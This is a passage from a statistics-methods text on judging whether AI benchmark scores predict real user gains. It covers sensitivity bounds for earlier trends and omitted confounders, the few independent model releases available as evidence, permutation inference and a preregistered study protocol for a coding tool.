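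Rambachan and Roth suggest $\bar M = 1$ as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the release as after it. That may be too low for a model release, because the release month brings advertising, new prices and rival launches, while the earlier months may have been quiet. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method by letting researchers weight earlier periods differently, so they could give more weight to months with other launches.

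A second version of the method suits steady trends. If H's future users had been gaining exactly 2 points every month, the best guess is that they would have gained 2 more without H, so the estimated effect is 3. If the monthly gain could have changed by up to $M$ points, the effect ranges from $3 - M$ to $3 + M$.

Sampling error widens all these ranges. Roth and colleagues note that the intervals tend to grow when researchers have measured the earlier divergence poorly. Noisy data therefore weaken the conclusion, whereas they make an ordinary test for earlier trends easier to pass.

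Real results can be much more fragile than the example. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) applies the method to Reddit activity. Its estimate for daily comments remains statistically significant only up to $\bar M = 0.30$, and its estimate for the number of commenters only up to 0.50. Hua's estimate of 1.4 points would no longer have a definite sign if the later drift were a little over half as large as the placebo estimate of 2.6.

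### The strength of an omitted confounder

Researchers who compare users of H and L at one point in time have no earlier trend to use as a yardstick. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, ask instead how strong an omitted confounder would have to be to explain the result. They measure its strength by the share of the remaining variation it accounts for, after the recorded factors, in both the treatment and the outcome. The robustness value is the share that would reduce the estimate to zero if it were the same for both:

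$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{df}}},$$

where $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is the residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients.

Suppose a study of about 100 firms finds that those using H do better, with $t = 2.5$ and 100 degrees of freedom. Then $f = 0.25$ and the robustness value is 22 percent. To explain the result, a confounder such as the quality of a firm's engineers would have to account for 22 percent of the remaining variation both in who uses H and in results. With the same $t$ and 10,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is only 2.5 percent, so a much weaker confounder could explain the result even though it is equally significant.

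Whether 22 percent is a lot depends on the setting, so Cinelli and Hazlett compare the confounder with a factor that researchers recorded. Their example is a study of whether violence in Darfur changed people's attitudes to peace. Attackers targeted women for sexual violence, so one can argue that, within a village, no unrecorded factor predicted exposure as strongly as gender. In a study of programmers, experience might be the factor used for comparison. Cinelli and Hazlett give formal bounds for this comparison because informal versions can mislead.

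Both methods calculate how much bias a result can withstand, but neither estimates how likely that bias is. Rambachan and Roth's bounds are usually easier to defend for a release with a long record, because they are based on how far the same groups have already drifted apart. Cinelli and Hazlett's measure doesn't require such a record but needs more outside knowledge. Few researchers use either kind of analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017 that had a clear non-experimental strategy for identifying causes, and only four of them included a formal sensitivity analysis.

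The robustness value needs a correction when whole groups receive the treatment, because a group-level confounder cannot explain differences between people in the same group (Strezhnev, 2026, *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*). The correction divides $f$ by $\eta$, where $\eta^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in results that lies between groups. In a study of how rising sea levels affect attitudes to climate policy across US counties, $\eta^2$ was 0.32, and the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4 to 12.7 percent.

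The correction can't be computed when there are only two models and the models are the groups. Once the regression controls for which model people used, no variation between the groups remains, so $\eta^2$ is zero and the formula divides by zero.

### The effective number of releases

The same problem affects any attempt to validate a benchmark with two models, however many people used them. Suppose each model's average result differs from what its score predicts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. Individual results have a standard deviation of 40 points, as they do when people complete 80 percent of tasks. With $n$ uses of each model, the variance of the gap around the predicted gap is

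$$2\left(3^2 + \frac{40^2}{n}\right).$$

Increasing the number of uses of each model from 1,000 to a million reduces the standard deviation of the gap from 4.6 points to 4.2. The researcher could then measure the gap between these two models very precisely, but would still have only one gap from which to judge the benchmark.

Comparing every pair of models adds no new information. Ten models give $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ pairs but only nine independent differences in score. Once we know how far nine of the models' scores are from the tenth's, subtraction gives the other 36 differences. A researcher who regresses the 45 gaps in results on the 45 gaps in score, with no intercept, gets the same slope as she would from the ten models themselves. But if she treats the pairs as independent, she will claim 44 degrees of freedom instead of 8, and her standard error will be about 2.3 times too small.

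Rankings have similar limits. If all $k!$ orders of $k$ models are equally likely, two rankings match perfectly by chance with probability $1/k!$.

| Models | Possible orders | Chance of a perfect match | Chance of a match with at most one neighbouring pair swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1/6 (16.7%) | 3/6 (50%) |
| 4 | 24 | 1/24 (4.2%) | 4/24 (16.7%) |
| 5 | 120 | 1/120 (0.8%) | 5/120 (4.2%) |
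| 6 | 720 | 1/720 (0.1%) | 6/720 (0.8%) |

These probabilities are one-sided, so a perfect reversal does not count as an extreme result. With four models, only a perfect match is significant at the 5 percent level.

Even these figures overstate the evidence when models share a developer. Suppose two developers each have an old and a new model, and the new one beats the old one in both rankings because everything about it is newer. Only $4!/(2! \times 2!) = 6$ orders are then possible, and the chance of a perfect match rises from 1/24 to 1/6. If each developer's models are also adjacent in both rankings, only two orders remain and the chance is 1/2. A useful check is therefore whether the benchmark predicts results better than release dates alone would.

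### Clustered and permutation inference

Models from one developer share data, methods and customers, so their results tend to miss the benchmark's prediction in the same direction. Let $m$ be the number of models per developer, $\rho_s$ the correlation between scores within a developer and $\rho_u$ the correlation between the misses. For estimating a slope, $k$ models are worth roughly

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (m - 1)\rho_s\rho_u}$$

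unrelated ones. Twelve models from three developers, with $\rho_s = 0.8$ and $\rho_u = 0.5$, give $12/2.2$, or between five and six.

Clustered standard errors allow for correlation among the models and users of the same developer by treating each developer, rather than each model or user, as one independent unit. But they are estimated from the variation between developers, and with only three developers they are unreliable and often too small.

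Permutation inference works better with few units. The researcher reassigns the treatment in every way that could have happened, recalculates the estimate each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real one. Suppose three of six firms get H early. There are 20 ways to choose three firms from six, so the smallest possible one-sided $p$-value is 1/20, however many people the firms employ. Shuffling individual employees instead could produce a tiny $p$-value, but it would treat them as if each received H separately. Similarly, shuffling the scores of three developers as whole blocks allows only six arrangements, so no result could be significant at the 5 percent level.

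The Reddit study ran a similar test across time by repeating its analysis at 66 earlier dates. With the real launch included, the smallest possible $p$-value would be 1/67, or about 1.5 percent, and even that would overstate the evidence because neighbouring dates share much of their data. A small $p$-value from any of these tests makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out confounding unless the assignment was close to random.

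### A protocol for one study

Suppose a company sells a coding tool that offers models from eight developers, and each developer replaces its model once during the year. Each customer uses one developer's model. The tool runs on twelve groups of servers, each with its own customers. For every replacement, the company switches six groups first and the rest four weeks later, in an order set by its maintenance schedule. A researcher wants to know whether a coding benchmark predicts how much customers gain.

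She first registers the estimand, which is the gain in the share of successful tasks per 10 points of benchmark score, inside this tool and at its usual prices. A task is successful if the customer accepts its code and doesn't undo it within seven days. She counts only tasks from the first three weeks after the switch, so that the seven days end before the waiting groups change models. She decides that a gain of less than 2 percentage points would be too small to guide customers.

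Next, she lists the exact version of each of the sixteen models, along with its system prompt, reasoning setting and any fallback model. She runs the benchmark on each model through the tool's own software before she sees any outcomes, and she audits the endpoints every week.

For each replacement $j$, a difference-in-differences between the two sets of server groups gives an effect $\tau_j$. She then fits

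$$\tau_j = a + \theta g_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $g_j$ is the new model's lead over the old one on the benchmark. The intercept $a$ is absent from the original validation equation. It captures any gain that comes with a new model regardless of its score. Without it, $\theta$ could be positive just because newer models usually have both higher scores and better results.

She also registers what will count as a failed check.

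| Check | Failure |
|---|---|
| Earlier trends | The 90 percent interval for the difference in trends extends beyond ±1 point |
| Placebo dates | The same interval is too wide or too far from zero at earlier maintenance dates with no new model |
| Negative control | Code that customers write with the AI switched off changes by more than 1 point |
| Balance | Recorded differences in tasks could shift the result by more than 1 point |
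| Versions | An endpoint's answers change between audits |
| Interference | Waiting customers' response times change by more than 10 percent, or results with the other developers' models change by more than 1 point |

Dropping every replacement that fails would bring back the pre-testing problem. She therefore keeps all eight in the main estimate, calculates a second slope without the failures, and reports Rambachan and Roth's bounds for each effect. For the individual effects, she can compare the real switching order with all 924 ways of choosing six server groups from twelve. For the slope, she can shuffle the eight score gaps among the developers in 40,320 ways.

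If the score gaps are 0, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 18 and 20 points, and the effects scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95 percent interval for the slope per 10 points of score will extend about 1.8 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 2.5 would give an interval from 0.7 to 4.3 and support the benchmark, while an estimate of 1 would give an interval from −0.8 to 2.8 and be inconclusive.

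An estimate of 0.1 would count against the benchmark, because its interval of −1.7 to 1.9 would exclude the smallest useful gain. Before accepting it, the researcher should ask what bias could have hidden a true gain of 2. The bias would have to be 3.8 points more negative for the replacement with a 20-point lead than for the one with no lead, which is nearly four times the limit she set for any single check.
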